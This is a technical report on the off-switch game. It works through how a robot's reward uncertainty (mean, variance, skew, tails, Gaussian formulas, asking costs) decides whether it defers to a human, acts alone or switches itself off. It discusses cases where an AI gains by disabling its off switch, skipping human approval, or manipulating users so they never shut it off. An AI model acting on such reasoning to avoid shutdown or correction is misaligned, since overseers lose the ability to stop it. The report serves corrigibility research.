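# How the shape of an agent's reward uncertainty determines whether it defers to humans

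## The choice between acting, asking and switching off

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a human and is unsure what the human wants. The robot can carry out a plan, drop it by switching itself off, or put it to the human, who either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to find out when a robot that calculates its own best move would leave the choice with the human. Two robots with the same best guess of the plan's value can differ sharply in how much they gain by asking, because they spread their probabilities differently over the values the plan might have.

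A machine with a fixed goal usually achieves more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. In 2015, before the off-switch game, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove that reason by adding terms to the machine's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read that work as achieving, at best, a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is instead whatever is good for the human, and the robot does not know exactly what that is.

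### The rules

The robot moves first. If it acts at once or switches itself off, the game is over. If it defers, it names the action it proposes and waits, and the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Write U for the value to the human of the proposed action. The payoffs are then:

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
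| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Both players receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. The human knows U, or at least chooses as if she did, while the robot has only a belief about U, expressed as a probability distribution. "Acting at once" covers anything that prevents the human from making the decision, including disabling the switch.

Shutdown has a value of zero by convention. Only differences in value affect a choice, so subtracting the value of shutdown from every outcome leaves the choice unchanged. U therefore measures how much better or worse the action is for the human than switching the robot off. A negative U means she would rather have the robot off.

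Deferring also commits the robot to following the human's decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that this makes it different from merely gathering information, since a robot that only wanted to learn could hear the human's "no" and go ahead anyway. When the human never errs, the commitment doesn't make the robot worse off, because it would want to follow her answer even without it.

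### The hotel

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives an example that can be worked by hand. Robbie, a robot assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Harriet. He does not know how she weighs comfort against price, and he considers every value of U from −40 to 60 equally likely.

If Robbie books at once, the expected value is 10, the average of that range. If he switches himself off, it is 0. If he asks, there is a 40% chance that U is negative, in which case Harriet switches him off and the result is 0. There is a 60% chance that U is between 0 and 60, with an average of 30, in which case Harriet lets him book. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18. The deference incentive, Δ, is the expected value of asking minus that of the better alternative, here 18 − 10 = 8.

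Russell also mentions the mirror image, a range from −60 to 40. Booking is now worth −10 on average, so without Harriet's help Robbie would switch himself off and get 0. Asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Δ is 8 again. Robbie gains by asking because Harriet may approve a plan he would otherwise have dropped.

Neth shifts the range up so that it runs from −10 to 90, which makes Robbie 90% sure that Harriet would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, although the range is as wide as before. If the human never errs, Δ stays positive as long as Robbie gives some probability to U being above zero and some to its being below zero. The game has no penalty for asking, but Russell notes that Harriet's time has value. If an interruption made her worse off by one unit, the confident Robbie would book without asking, while the Robbie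 of the original example would still ask.

### When an average is enough

For many decisions, a robot can ignore its uncertainty about values and use their averages. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proved a general version of this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their result applies to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which each action leads with known probabilities from one state to another and each state carries a reward. The total value of a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weights are how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Because these weights don't depend on the rewards, a policy's average value is the same weighted sum of the average rewards. A robot unsure of the rewards can therefore put the average reward in each state and solve that single problem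 to find the best policy under its uncertainty. If Robbie has no telephone, he should make the same booking whether its value is exactly 10 or anywhere from −40 to 60 with an average of 10.

The argument holds only if the robot can learn nothing more about the rewards before it acts. Harriet's answer violates this condition. When Robbie asks, he receives U if U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). This is no longer a weighted sum, because its graph is flat at zero until U becomes positive and then rises. Applying the function to the average U gives max(10, 0) = 10, whereas averaging the function over the whole range gives 18. The difference of 8 is Δ, and replacing the belief with its mean leaves it out.

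It matters that Harriet's answer depends on U. Suppose she approved 60% of proposals at random, without looking at the hotel. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from booking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike, which stops the robot without giving it any information. A robot that wants to do well by its owner has good reason to protect itself from such shutdowns, just as it would install a lightning rod.

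### Two models of the human

In this game, a rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative. The hotel calculations all assumed that Harriet is rational, which requires her to understand the proposal, know what it is worth to her, and answer accordingly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she allows the action is

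1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

a logistic curve, which climbs smoothly from near 0 for very bad actions to near 1 for very good ones. The noise parameter β is in the same units as U. With β = 10, Harriet wrongly rejects a hotel worth 60 about once in 400 times and wrongly accepts one worth −40 about 2% of the time, but she turns down a hotel worth 5 on 38% of occasions. At U = 0 she tosses a coin, harmlessly. As β falls towards zero she becomes the rational human; as it grows without limit she tosses a coin about everything. At β = 100 she already rejects the hotel worth 60 about 35% of the time.

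Noise in the human's choices matters most when the robot is certain of an action's value. Suppose Robbie knows for certain that the hotel is worth 10. A rational Harriet would approve it, so asking and booking both yield 10. A noisy Harriet with β = 10 approves it 73% of the time, so asking yields 7.3 and Robbie does better to book without asking. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

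The logistic curve and the bell-shaped belief that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pair with it are assumptions of convenience. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues object to both as unrealistic. They add that the original analysis treats the human as an irrational player, whereas a full game would have two players who each choose well. Their objection to the assumptions does not affect the result for the rational human, which holds for any belief with a finite average. It does affect everything the original paper calculates about error, because the derivation uses the bell shape.

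### Words for the shape of a belief

A curve can show the robot's belief about U, with the possible values of U on the horizontal axis. The curve is higher where the robot thinks a value is more likely. In the hotel example, it is flat between −40 and 60 and zero everywhere else.

The mean, μ, is the point where the hill would balance if you cut it out of cardboard. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation σ, gives the typical distance in the units of U. For the hotel belief, the variance is about 833 and σ is about 29. Neth's version has the same σ but one sixteenth of the incentive, so σ alone does not determine how much a robot gains by asking.

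The support of the robot's belief is the range of values to which it gives any probability. A belief is bounded if that range has both a lower and an upper limit, as it does in the hotel example. If the whole range lies above zero, a rational human would never say no, so Robbie gains nothing by asking.

The tails of a distribution are the parts far from its mean. The tails of a Gaussian, or bell curve, thin out very fast, so a value more than three standard deviations above the mean has a chance of about 1 in 740. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponentially thinning sides, puts that chance at about 1 in 140 for the same mean and standard deviation. The Laplace is still not "heavy-tailed", because that term means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential.

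A belief is skewed when it is lopsided. If a hotel is worth 5 with 90% probability and −35 with 10%, its mean value is 1, just above zero, but the distribution has a long left tail. A belief is multimodal when it has several separate peaks, or modes. For example, Robbie might think that Harriet is either travelling for work and wants comfort or saving for a house and wants the cheapest bed in town, with little probability in between.

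None of these shapes is unusual. Ramachandran and Amir, who infer a person's rewards from her behaviour, suggest starting with a uniform distribution when one knows nothing about the rewards, and with a Gaussian or a Laplace when most states probably matter little. For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they suggest a distribution with peaks at both ends. They also note that the posterior, the belief after seeing the evidence, is typically multimodal in such problems.

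### Three kinds of spread

A wide range of numbers often reflects something other than the kind of uncertainty that makes a robot defer.

Suppose Robbie is considering two hotels with the same possible payoffs. At the first, Harriet knows whether she would love the place (60) or loathe it (−40), but Robbie does not and gives each an even chance. Asking her is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, compared with 10 for booking, so Δ is 20. At the second, Robbie knows Harriet's tastes perfectly, and a quiet night is worth 60 to her and a noisy one −40. The street is noisy half the time, and neither of them can find out in advance which kind of night it will be. Harriet would therefore also value booking at 10. Robbie knows she will approve, so Δ is 0.

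In the second hotel, the randomness is in the action's results, which are part of the world's dynamics. Ramachandran and Amir separate these dynamics from rewards by using one symbol for the probabilities of moving between states and another for the probabilities of the rewards. But if Harriet knows the street's schedule, she can tell Robbie about the noise, which then becomes part of his uncertainty about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a robot that knew a human's utility function exactly could still need the switch, because the human may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

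Reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score outputs or actions, produce another kind of spread. Suppose such a model scores a thousand hotels, and the scores fill the range from −40 to 60. Their distribution looks just like Robbie's belief in Russell's example, but it shows how hotels differ from one another rather than how uncertain Robbie is about any one of them. For the hotel Robbie proposes, the model gives a single score, say 10. A robot that takes this score at face value has no uncertainty about the hotel, so Δ is 0 however much the other 999 scores vary. To turn the score into an uncertain belief, Robbie would also need a probability for each possible error in that score.

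Only uncertainty about the value of the proposed action counts as the belief in this game.

### Deference and corrigibility

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them. The term comes from Soares and colleagues, whose four requirements Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thorstad limits his discussion to the first requirement and closely related issues. He contrasts the four requirements with Elliott Thornley's narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent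 or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Deference in the off-switch game meets the first requirement, but Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit robots of this type with meeting all four in some toy problems. In this game, the robot meets the other three trivially, because it cannot lie, its switch cannot wear out and it cannot build a successor. The game leaves out behaviour like that in their own example, where a chatbot trained to keep people talking can steer the conversation so that the user never thinks of ending it, or open a new window after the user has closed the old one.

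Carey and Everitt also point out that a system could avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that turning it off would do real damage. Even a clear-headed human would then leave it on. In the off-switch game, shutdown has a value of zero by definition, so such a robot would appear only as one with a high U. Carey and Everitt instead let zero stand for a neutral level of welfare and require that shutdown never leave the human below it in expectation.

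Later models relax some of the rules. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version in which the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, so the human may not know what the action is worth. The assumption about the robot's motive is harder to relax. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the original result assumes an agent already trying to serve the human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem.

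The off-switch game belongs to a wider family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine helps a human whose values it must infer. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that an off switch should be a last resort that works even when the programmers have made large errors elsewhere, including in the robot's initial belief. Carey would put the switch in a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify. The robot in the off-switch game has no such module. It defers when its belief makes deferring the best move, so a sufficiently wrong belief can remove its reason to defer.

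## The value of asking for any belief

The calculation for Robbie's hotel works for any belief with a finite mean and uses only two numbers, the expected gain and the expected loss. Beliefs with the same mean and standard deviation can differ widely in both numbers, and therefore in how much a robot gains by asking.

### Gains and losses

The expected gain, P, is the average of max(U, 0), in which negative values count as zero. The expected loss, N, is the average of max(−U, 0), in which positive values count as zero and negative values count as positive amounts. Robbie's belief is flat from −40 to 60, so P = 0.6 × 30 = 18 and N = 0.4 × 20 = 8.

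Acting at once brings the gains and the losses together, so it is worth P − N, which is the mean μ. Switching off is worth 0. If asking is free and the human is rational, she lets the gains through and stops the losses, so deferring is worth P. The deference incentive is therefore

Δ = P − max(P − N, 0) = min(P, N).

If μ is positive, the robot would act without asking, so asking avoids the expected loss N. If μ is negative, it would switch itself off without asking, so asking recovers the expected gain P.

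The formula has a second form. P + N is the average size of U regardless of its sign, written E|U|, and the gap between P and N is |μ|. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them, so

Δ = (E|U| − |μ|)/2.

For Robbie this gives (26 − 10)/2 = 8, as before. Δ is large when big positive and big negative values cancel in the average, and zero when every possible value has the same sign.

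No other feature of the belief affects Δ. Wängberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by simplifying the game. They merge all the positive values of U into one branch and all the negative values into another, keeping only each branch's probability and average, because the players' choices depend only on the sign of U. If Robbie's flat belief were replaced by a 60% chance of 30 and a 40% chance of −20, he would still gain 8 by asking.

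### Theorem 1 and free information

Theorem 1, the central result of the off-switch paper, is that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Both parts follow from Δ = min(P, N), because neither P nor N can be negative and each is positive whenever its side of zero has any probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem in decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value.

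The theorem is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces its history. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence. Good showed that a person who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Good acknowledged the influence of a 1961 book on statistical decisions by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

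The proof compares choosing now with looking first. A person who chooses now takes the option with the highest average value. A person who looks first takes the best option for each possible observation, so their expected result is the average of those best values. Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof rests on the fact that the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima. In the hotel example, booking at once gives the maximum of the average, which is 10, and asking gives the average of the maxima, which is 18. The two are equal only if the same option is best after every answer.

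Raiffa and Schlaifer also analysed a choice with the same structure as Robbie's, between an option of known value and one of uncertain value. In *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, Bickel (2008) describes an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. Its belief about the well's value is a bell curve with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, and not drilling yields zero. If the company is indifferent to risk, learning the exact value before deciding would be worth about $3.96 million. A robot with the same belief about U, measured in millions, has a Δ of 3.96. A one-word answer is worth as much to the robot as the exact figure would be, because only the sign of U affects its decision.

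### Deferring is never worse, whatever U is

Good's theorem is about averages, and free information can still do harm in a particular case. A survey that is usually right may lead the oil company to pass up a good well. In the off-switch game with a rational human, asking can't do this kind of harm:

| True value of U | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | U | 0 | U |
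| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | U | 0 | 0 |

In every row, deferring does at least as well as either alternative. This comparison doesn't depend on probabilities, so it holds whether the robot's belief is a bell curve, has six peaks or is simply wrong. The shape of the belief affects Δ, the robot's expected gain from asking, but even a mistaken belief can't reduce it below zero. If the robot is wrongly certain that U is positive, Δ is zero and the robot might either ask or act.

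This makes the result more robust than Good's theorem in one respect. Neth objects that the theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, although exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction. That is a serious problem for a robot that hears Harriet's answer and then decides for itself, but a robot committed to following her answer doesn't need to update its beliefs. As long as it keeps the commitment and Harriet never errs, it receives the larger of U and 0 however badly it reasons afterwards, so even an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes has no reason to avoid asking.

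Asking must also leave U itself unchanged. Schwarz describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel but can first find out, for free, who the villain is. Finding out spoils the book, so the reader is better off not looking. Robbie would face the same problem if the hotel were a birthday surprise. If the surprise accounts for 15 of the hotel's value of 60, the hotel is worth only 45 once Harriet has approved it.

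Good's theorem also requires that the agent's actions not change the probabilities of the states of the world. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this requirement and points out that it often fails in games. The off-switch game satisfies it because U is fixed before the robot moves.

### Why variance is not enough

For Gaussian beliefs with a given mean, Δ rises with the standard deviation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot this relationship and conclude that, in general, a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch. If "more uncertain" means a larger variance, this conclusion doesn't hold for beliefs of other shapes. Bickel cites a 1974 result by Gould that greater uncertainty need not make information more valuable. In the off-switch game, the variance limits how large Δ can be, but Δ can be tiny even when the variance is large.

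The upper limit comes from comparing two kinds of average. The average size of U can't exceed its root mean square, which is √(μ² + σ²). Substituting this for E|U| in the formula gives

Δ ≤ (√(μ² + σ²) − |μ|)/2.

A belief reaches the limit when all its possible values are the same distance M from zero, where M = √(μ² + σ²). The robot then assigns probability (1 + μ/M)/2 to U = M and the remaining probability to U = −M. With Robbie's mean of 10 and variance of 833, M is 30.6 and the probability that U = M is 66%. Asking gains him 10.3 under this belief, compared with 8 under the flat belief.

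To bring Δ close to zero with the same mean and variance, put almost all the probability near the mean and the rest on one extreme value. Suppose a disaster has a small probability ε. The belief has the right mean and variance if the disaster is worth μ − σ√((1 − ε)/ε) and the ordinary outcome is worth μ + σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). When μ is positive and ε is small, the expected loss is

N = σ√(ε(1 − ε)) − εμ,

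which falls towards zero as the disaster becomes rarer, even though the disaster itself gets worse. Every belief in this table has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 28.9:

| Belief about the hotel | Δ |
|---|---|
| 66% chance of 30.6, 34% chance of −30.6 | 10.3 |
| Flat from −40 to 60 | 8 |
| 99% chance of 12.9, 1% chance of −277 | 2.8 |
| 99.99% chance of 10.3, 0.01% chance of −2,877 | 0.29 |
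| 99.99% chance of 9.7, 0.01% chance of 2,897 | 0 |

The variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, so one extreme value can account for nearly all of it. In the fourth row, the disaster of −2,877 accounts for nearly all the variance but adds only 0.0001 × 2,877 = 0.29 to the expected loss. In the last row, the extreme value is a windfall, and Harriet would approve the booking with or without it, so her answer has no value to Robbie, however large his standard deviation.

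A small standard deviation, however, does guarantee a small incentive. If σ were 2 and the mean still 10, Δ could not exceed 0.1 whatever the belief's shape. When the mean is zero, Δ is at most σ/2. It can be arbitrarily close to zero but is always positive, because a belief with some spread and a mean of zero must include both positive and negative values.

The value of asking depends on the belief's mean as much as on its spread. Bickel reports a 1982 proof by Mehrez and Stulman that, for a belief of fixed shape, perfect information is most valuable when the two options have equal expected value. In the off-switch game, this happens when μ = 0. Raising the mean increases P and decreases N, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. For a flat belief 100 units wide, Δ is 12.5 at a mean of 0, 8 at a mean of 10, 0.5 at a mean of 40, and zero at means of 50 or more.

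### When asking has a cost

Suppose each question reduces the payoff by c, because it takes the human's time or causes a delay. Deferring is then worth P − c, and the robot defers only if Δ, still the incentive without this reduction, exceeds c. Since Δ is the smaller of P and N, both the expected gain and the expected loss must exceed c.

If asking reduces the robot's payoff by even a small amount c, deferring is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as acting without asking. If U turns out to be 60, a robot that books without asking gets 60 and a robot that asks gets 60 − c. Whether to ask now depends on the size of Δ, which depends on the probabilities. With c = 1, Robbie asks under the first three beliefs in the table. Under the fourth, he books without asking, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster where U = −2,877.

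Robbie is right not to ask, by his own estimates, because asking would lose him 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.29. But he would ask if he put the chance of disaster above about 1 in 2,900. His decision therefore depends on the part of his belief for which he probably has the least evidence. If he has underestimated the chance of disaster by a factor of four, he makes the wrong choice, and he would need a great many bookings to tell 1 in 10,000 from 4 in 10,000.

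The limit on Δ also means that a robot has no reason to ask unless σ² is greater than 4c(c + |μ|). With a mean of 10 and a cost of 1, the standard deviation must be above 6.6. This condition isn't sufficient, since the last two rows of the table satisfy it easily and still give no reason to ask.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns what the human likes from her messages, each of which lowers her utility. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot infers her taste. It can then make a new recipe, keep to her old one or leave the choice to her, which requires another message from her. They prove that a robot certain of her taste never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. If messages didn't lower her utility, that robot would be indifferent between deferring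 and deciding itself. In the general formula, certainty makes either P or N zero, so Δ is zero and any loss of utility from the extra message exceeds it.

Benavoli and colleagues use Gaussian beliefs, which give some probability to both positive and negative values of U unless σ is zero. Under other beliefs, a robot can be very unsure of the size of U and still never ask because it is certain of the sign, as with the windfall in the table.

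They interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, and advise people who value the switch not to penalise messages to the robot. That interpretation is natural in a game where the robot can only act, do nothing or ask. In other settings, the robot can avoid the burden of asking without disabling the switch. If the human could press a working switch without being prompted, a robot that skipped the question to save her time would have no further reason to disable the switch.

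Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a sofa cushion. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. A robot that weighs the burden of asking against the value of the answer will sometimes act without asking, though it still shuts down if someone tells it to. They leave open whether to call this second robot corrigible, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

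They also consider breaking a long task into simple steps, so that the human can judge each proposal reliably. More steps mean more questions with lower stakes, and Δ shrinks in proportion to the stakes. If Robbie splits a job into a hundred steps, each with a value somewhere between −0.4 and 0.6, Δ for each step is 0.08. If he loses 0.1 for each question, asking about every step would gain 8 and lose 10, so he asks about none, though he would have accepted the same 0.1 loss to ask about the hotel.

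In a more recent model, the robot also knows something that the human does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and the load will fall, but it is unsure how much the operator cares about safety compared with speed. It assigns a 50% probability to the grasp being worth −840 to her; otherwise, she wouldn't want to stop it. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. Because the robot can't switch itself off in this model, asking is worthwhile whenever the expected loss from the grasp exceeds 100. Here that loss is 0.5 × 840 = 420, and asking would be worthwhile at any probability above 100/840, or about 12%.

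All this assumes that the operator's answer reflects what the robot has seen. From the floor, she puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and values a safe grasp at 430, so the grasp looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her. If she relies on that estimate, she approves the grasp when asked. The robot would then lose 100 by asking without changing the outcome, so it goes ahead without asking, and the load falls. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she takes the question as a warning and stops the grasp.

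## Gaussian beliefs

Two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, fix a Gaussian belief completely, so they also fix Δ.

### The formula for a rational human

When the human is rational, the deference incentive is

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

The ratio μ/σ is the distance from zero to the mean, measured in standard deviations. φ(z) = 0.399 × exp(−z²/2) is the height at z of the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z, so Φ(−|μ|/σ) is the probability that U and its mean have opposite signs, in which case the human overrules the robot's best guess.

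*Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) gives the expected gain under a Gaussian, which in this report's notation is P = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). Subtracting max(μ, 0) from P gives Δ.

If μ = 1 and σ = 2, the mean is half a standard deviation above zero, φ(0.5) is 0.3521 and Φ(−0.5) is 0.3085. Then Δ = 2 × 0.3521 − 1 × 0.3085, or about 0.396. Acting at once is worth 1, so deferring is worth about 1.40. Bickel's oil well has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, both ten times as large, which is why its value of information was 3.96.

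Because Δ scales with the belief in this way, Δ divided by σ depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero:

| Distance of the mean from zero | Chance that the human overrules the robot | Δ/σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 0.198 |
| 1σ | 16% | 0.083 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.0085 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.0004 |

When the mean of the robot's belief is three standard deviations from zero, the robot gains about a thousandth as much from asking as it would if the mean were zero. A penalty of σ/1000 for asking would then be enough to stop it from doing so.

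Differentiating the formula shows that a small increase in σ raises Δ by φ(μ/σ) times that increase, and φ is always positive. Moving the mean slightly further from zero lowers Δ by Φ(−|μ|/σ) times the distance moved. In the example, these rates are 0.35 for σ and 0.31 for the mean.

If every possible value of U rises by one unit, a robot that acts alone gains the whole unit, but a robot that defers gains it only when the human says yes. The advantage of deferring therefore shrinks by the probability that she says no. Widening the bell curve makes the good outcomes better and the bad ones worse. These changes cancel for a robot that acts alone, but a robot that defers keeps the better outcomes while the human stops the worse ones, so the advantage of deferring grows.

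A Gaussian's variance can grow only if the whole distribution widens, whereas the beliefs with a large σ and almost no Δ got their variance from one rare, extreme value. Stretching a belief evenly about its mean never lowers Δ, whether or not the belief is Gaussian.

Lee and colleagues warn that the formula can mislead when the belief isn't Gaussian. They tested a three-option version on a trial of inhaler therapies with 449 patients. Assuming a Gaussian, they valued perfect information about which therapy was best at $1,019, and a resampling method without that assumption gave $976. The two values are close, as expected, because the uncertainty concerned averages over many patients, and averages of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian. Robbie's uncertainty about whether Harriet would like a particular hotel doesn't concern such an average, so there is no similar reason to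 expect it to be Gaussian.

### Theorem 2

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) the slope of that curve. For a rational human, π jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For a noisily rational human, it is the logistic curve. A correction is any case in which the human overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action with a positive mean or by allowing one with a negative mean. Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that, for a Gaussian belief,

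Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(correction).

In the proof, a robot that defers receives U if the human allows the action, which happens with probability π(U), and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of deferring is E[Uπ(U)]. Writing U as μ + (U − μ), where μ is the mean of U, splits this into μE[π(U)] + E[(U − μ)π(U)].

The second step uses Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein. For a Gaussian and any smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast,

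E[(U − μ)f(U)] = σ²E[f′(U)].

The lemma holds because a Gaussian density p has slope p′(u) = −(u − μ)p(u)/σ². Replacing (u − μ)p(u) with −σ²p′(u) inside the average and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to f. The boundary term vanishes because p falls to zero at both ends. With f = π, deferring is worth μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)].

The last step subtracts the value of the best alternative. If μ is positive, the alternative is worth μ, and μE[π(U)] − μ equals −μ times the probability that the human switches the robot off. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, and μE[π(U)] equals −|μ| times the probability that she allows the action. In both cases, this is the probability of a correction, which completes the proof. The theorem is correct, but the printed proof assigns the wrong sign of μ to each of its two cases. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*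 (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) repeats the error.

The second term, |μ|Pr(correction), is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random at the same overall rate. The first term is what it gains because corrections depend on the action's value. The slope π′ measures how much more likely the human is to approve a slightly better action, so E[π′(U)] is a rough measure of how well her answers track the action's value. If this average is negative, she tends to approve worse actions more readily, and the robot should never ask.

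For a rational human, π′ is a spike at zero, and its average is the belief's density there, φ(μ/σ)/σ. Multiplying by σ² gives σφ(μ/σ), and the chance of a correction is Φ(−|μ|/σ), so the theorem reduces to the earlier formula. Δ doesn't grow in proportion to σ², despite the theorem's σ² factor, because a wider belief puts less of its probability near zero, where the human's answer changes.

For a noisily rational human, the average slope is E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/β. (The thesis uses the inverse of this β, so larger values there mean fewer errors.) The product π(1 − π) reaches its maximum of 1/4 when she is equally likely to say yes or no, and is close to zero when her answer is predictable.

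With μ = 1 and σ = 2 as before, and β = 1, numerical integration gives an average slope of 0.1405 and a 35.2% chance of a correction, so Δ = 4 × 0.1405 − 0.352 = 0.21. The human's errors have reduced the robot's incentive to defer by about half. With β = 2, the average slope is 0.0995 and the chance of a correction is 39.8%, so the two terms are equal and Δ is zero.

### Act, ask or switch off

That exact zero isn't an accident. For a Gaussian belief and a logistic human, the robot gains by asking exactly when

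σ² > 2β|μ|.

To see why, suppose μ is positive and compare U = −x with U = +x, for some x > 0. If the human says no, the robot avoids a loss of x when U is −x and misses a gain of x when U is +x. Under the logistic curve, she is exp(x/β) times as likely to say no at −x as at +x. Under the Gaussian, U is exp(2μx/σ²) times as likely to be +x as −x. The avoided losses therefore outweigh the missed gains at every x if 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ², and at no x if it is smaller. If μ is negative, the same argument applies to her saying yes.

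On a chart with the mean on the horizontal axis and the variance on the vertical axis, this condition forms a V with its point at the origin. Inside the V, the robot asks. To the right of it, the robot acts without asking, and to the left it switches itself off. The paper's plots show the same three regions. The V narrows as the human becomes more error-prone, and if the human is rational, it covers every belief with nonzero variance. At a mean of exactly zero, the robot asks however large β is, because it expects no value from either acting or switching off. The example of the toddler in the self-driving car falls far to the right of the V, because the robot is confident and the human is very unreliable.

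Suppose Robbie's belief about the hotel were Gaussian, with the same mean of 10 and variance of 833 as before. He would ask Harriet if β were below 833/20, or about 42. At that level of noise, she would turn down a hotel worth 60 about 19% of the time. If his standard deviation were only 10, the limit would be 100/20 = 5. A Harriet with β = 5 rejects a hotel worth 10 only 12% of the time, but Robbie would book without asking her if she were any noisier.

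### Stein's lemma and other shapes

Only the second step of the proof needs a Gaussian. The quantity E[(U − μ)π(U)] is the covariance of U with the human's approval, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. For any belief with a finite mean, then,

Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |μ|Pr(correction).

Stein's lemma expresses the covariance as the variance times an average slope. As *Stein-type covariance identities* (2018) explains, the lemma holds only for Gaussian distributions. For other beliefs, a quantity that changes with U must replace the constant σ².

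Statisticians call that quantity the Stein kernel. Ley, Reinert and Swan (2014), in *Stein's method for comparison of univariate distributions*, define it for a density p as

τ(u) = (1/p(u)) × ∫ (y − μ)p(y) dy, with the integral running from u to the top of the range.

It satisfies E[(U − μ)f(U)] = E[τ(U)f′(U)], so the general version of Theorem 2 is

Δ = E[τ(U)π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(correction).

*Distances between nested densities* (2015) notes that the kernel is never negative and that its average is the variance. The examples from Ley and colleagues give these kernels for three beliefs:

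| Belief | Stein kernel τ(U) | Where it is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ² | The same everywhere |
| Uniform on [a, b] | (U − a)(b − U)/2 | In the middle, falling to zero at the ends |
| Student's t, centred on zero, with k degrees of freedom | (U² + k)/(k − 1) | Far from the mean, growing without limit |

Student's t distribution is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has heavier tails, which get heavier as k gets smaller. More generally, *Weighted Poincaré inequalities, concentration inequalities and tail bounds* (2018) shows that a distribution whose kernel stays below a fixed limit has tails that thin out about as fast as a Gaussian's.

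Robbie's original flat belief provides a check. A rational Harriet's approval jumps at U = 0, where the kernel is 40 × 60/2 = 1,200. The density is 0.01, so the first term is 12. The chance of a correction is 40%, so the second term is 4. The difference is 8, as before.

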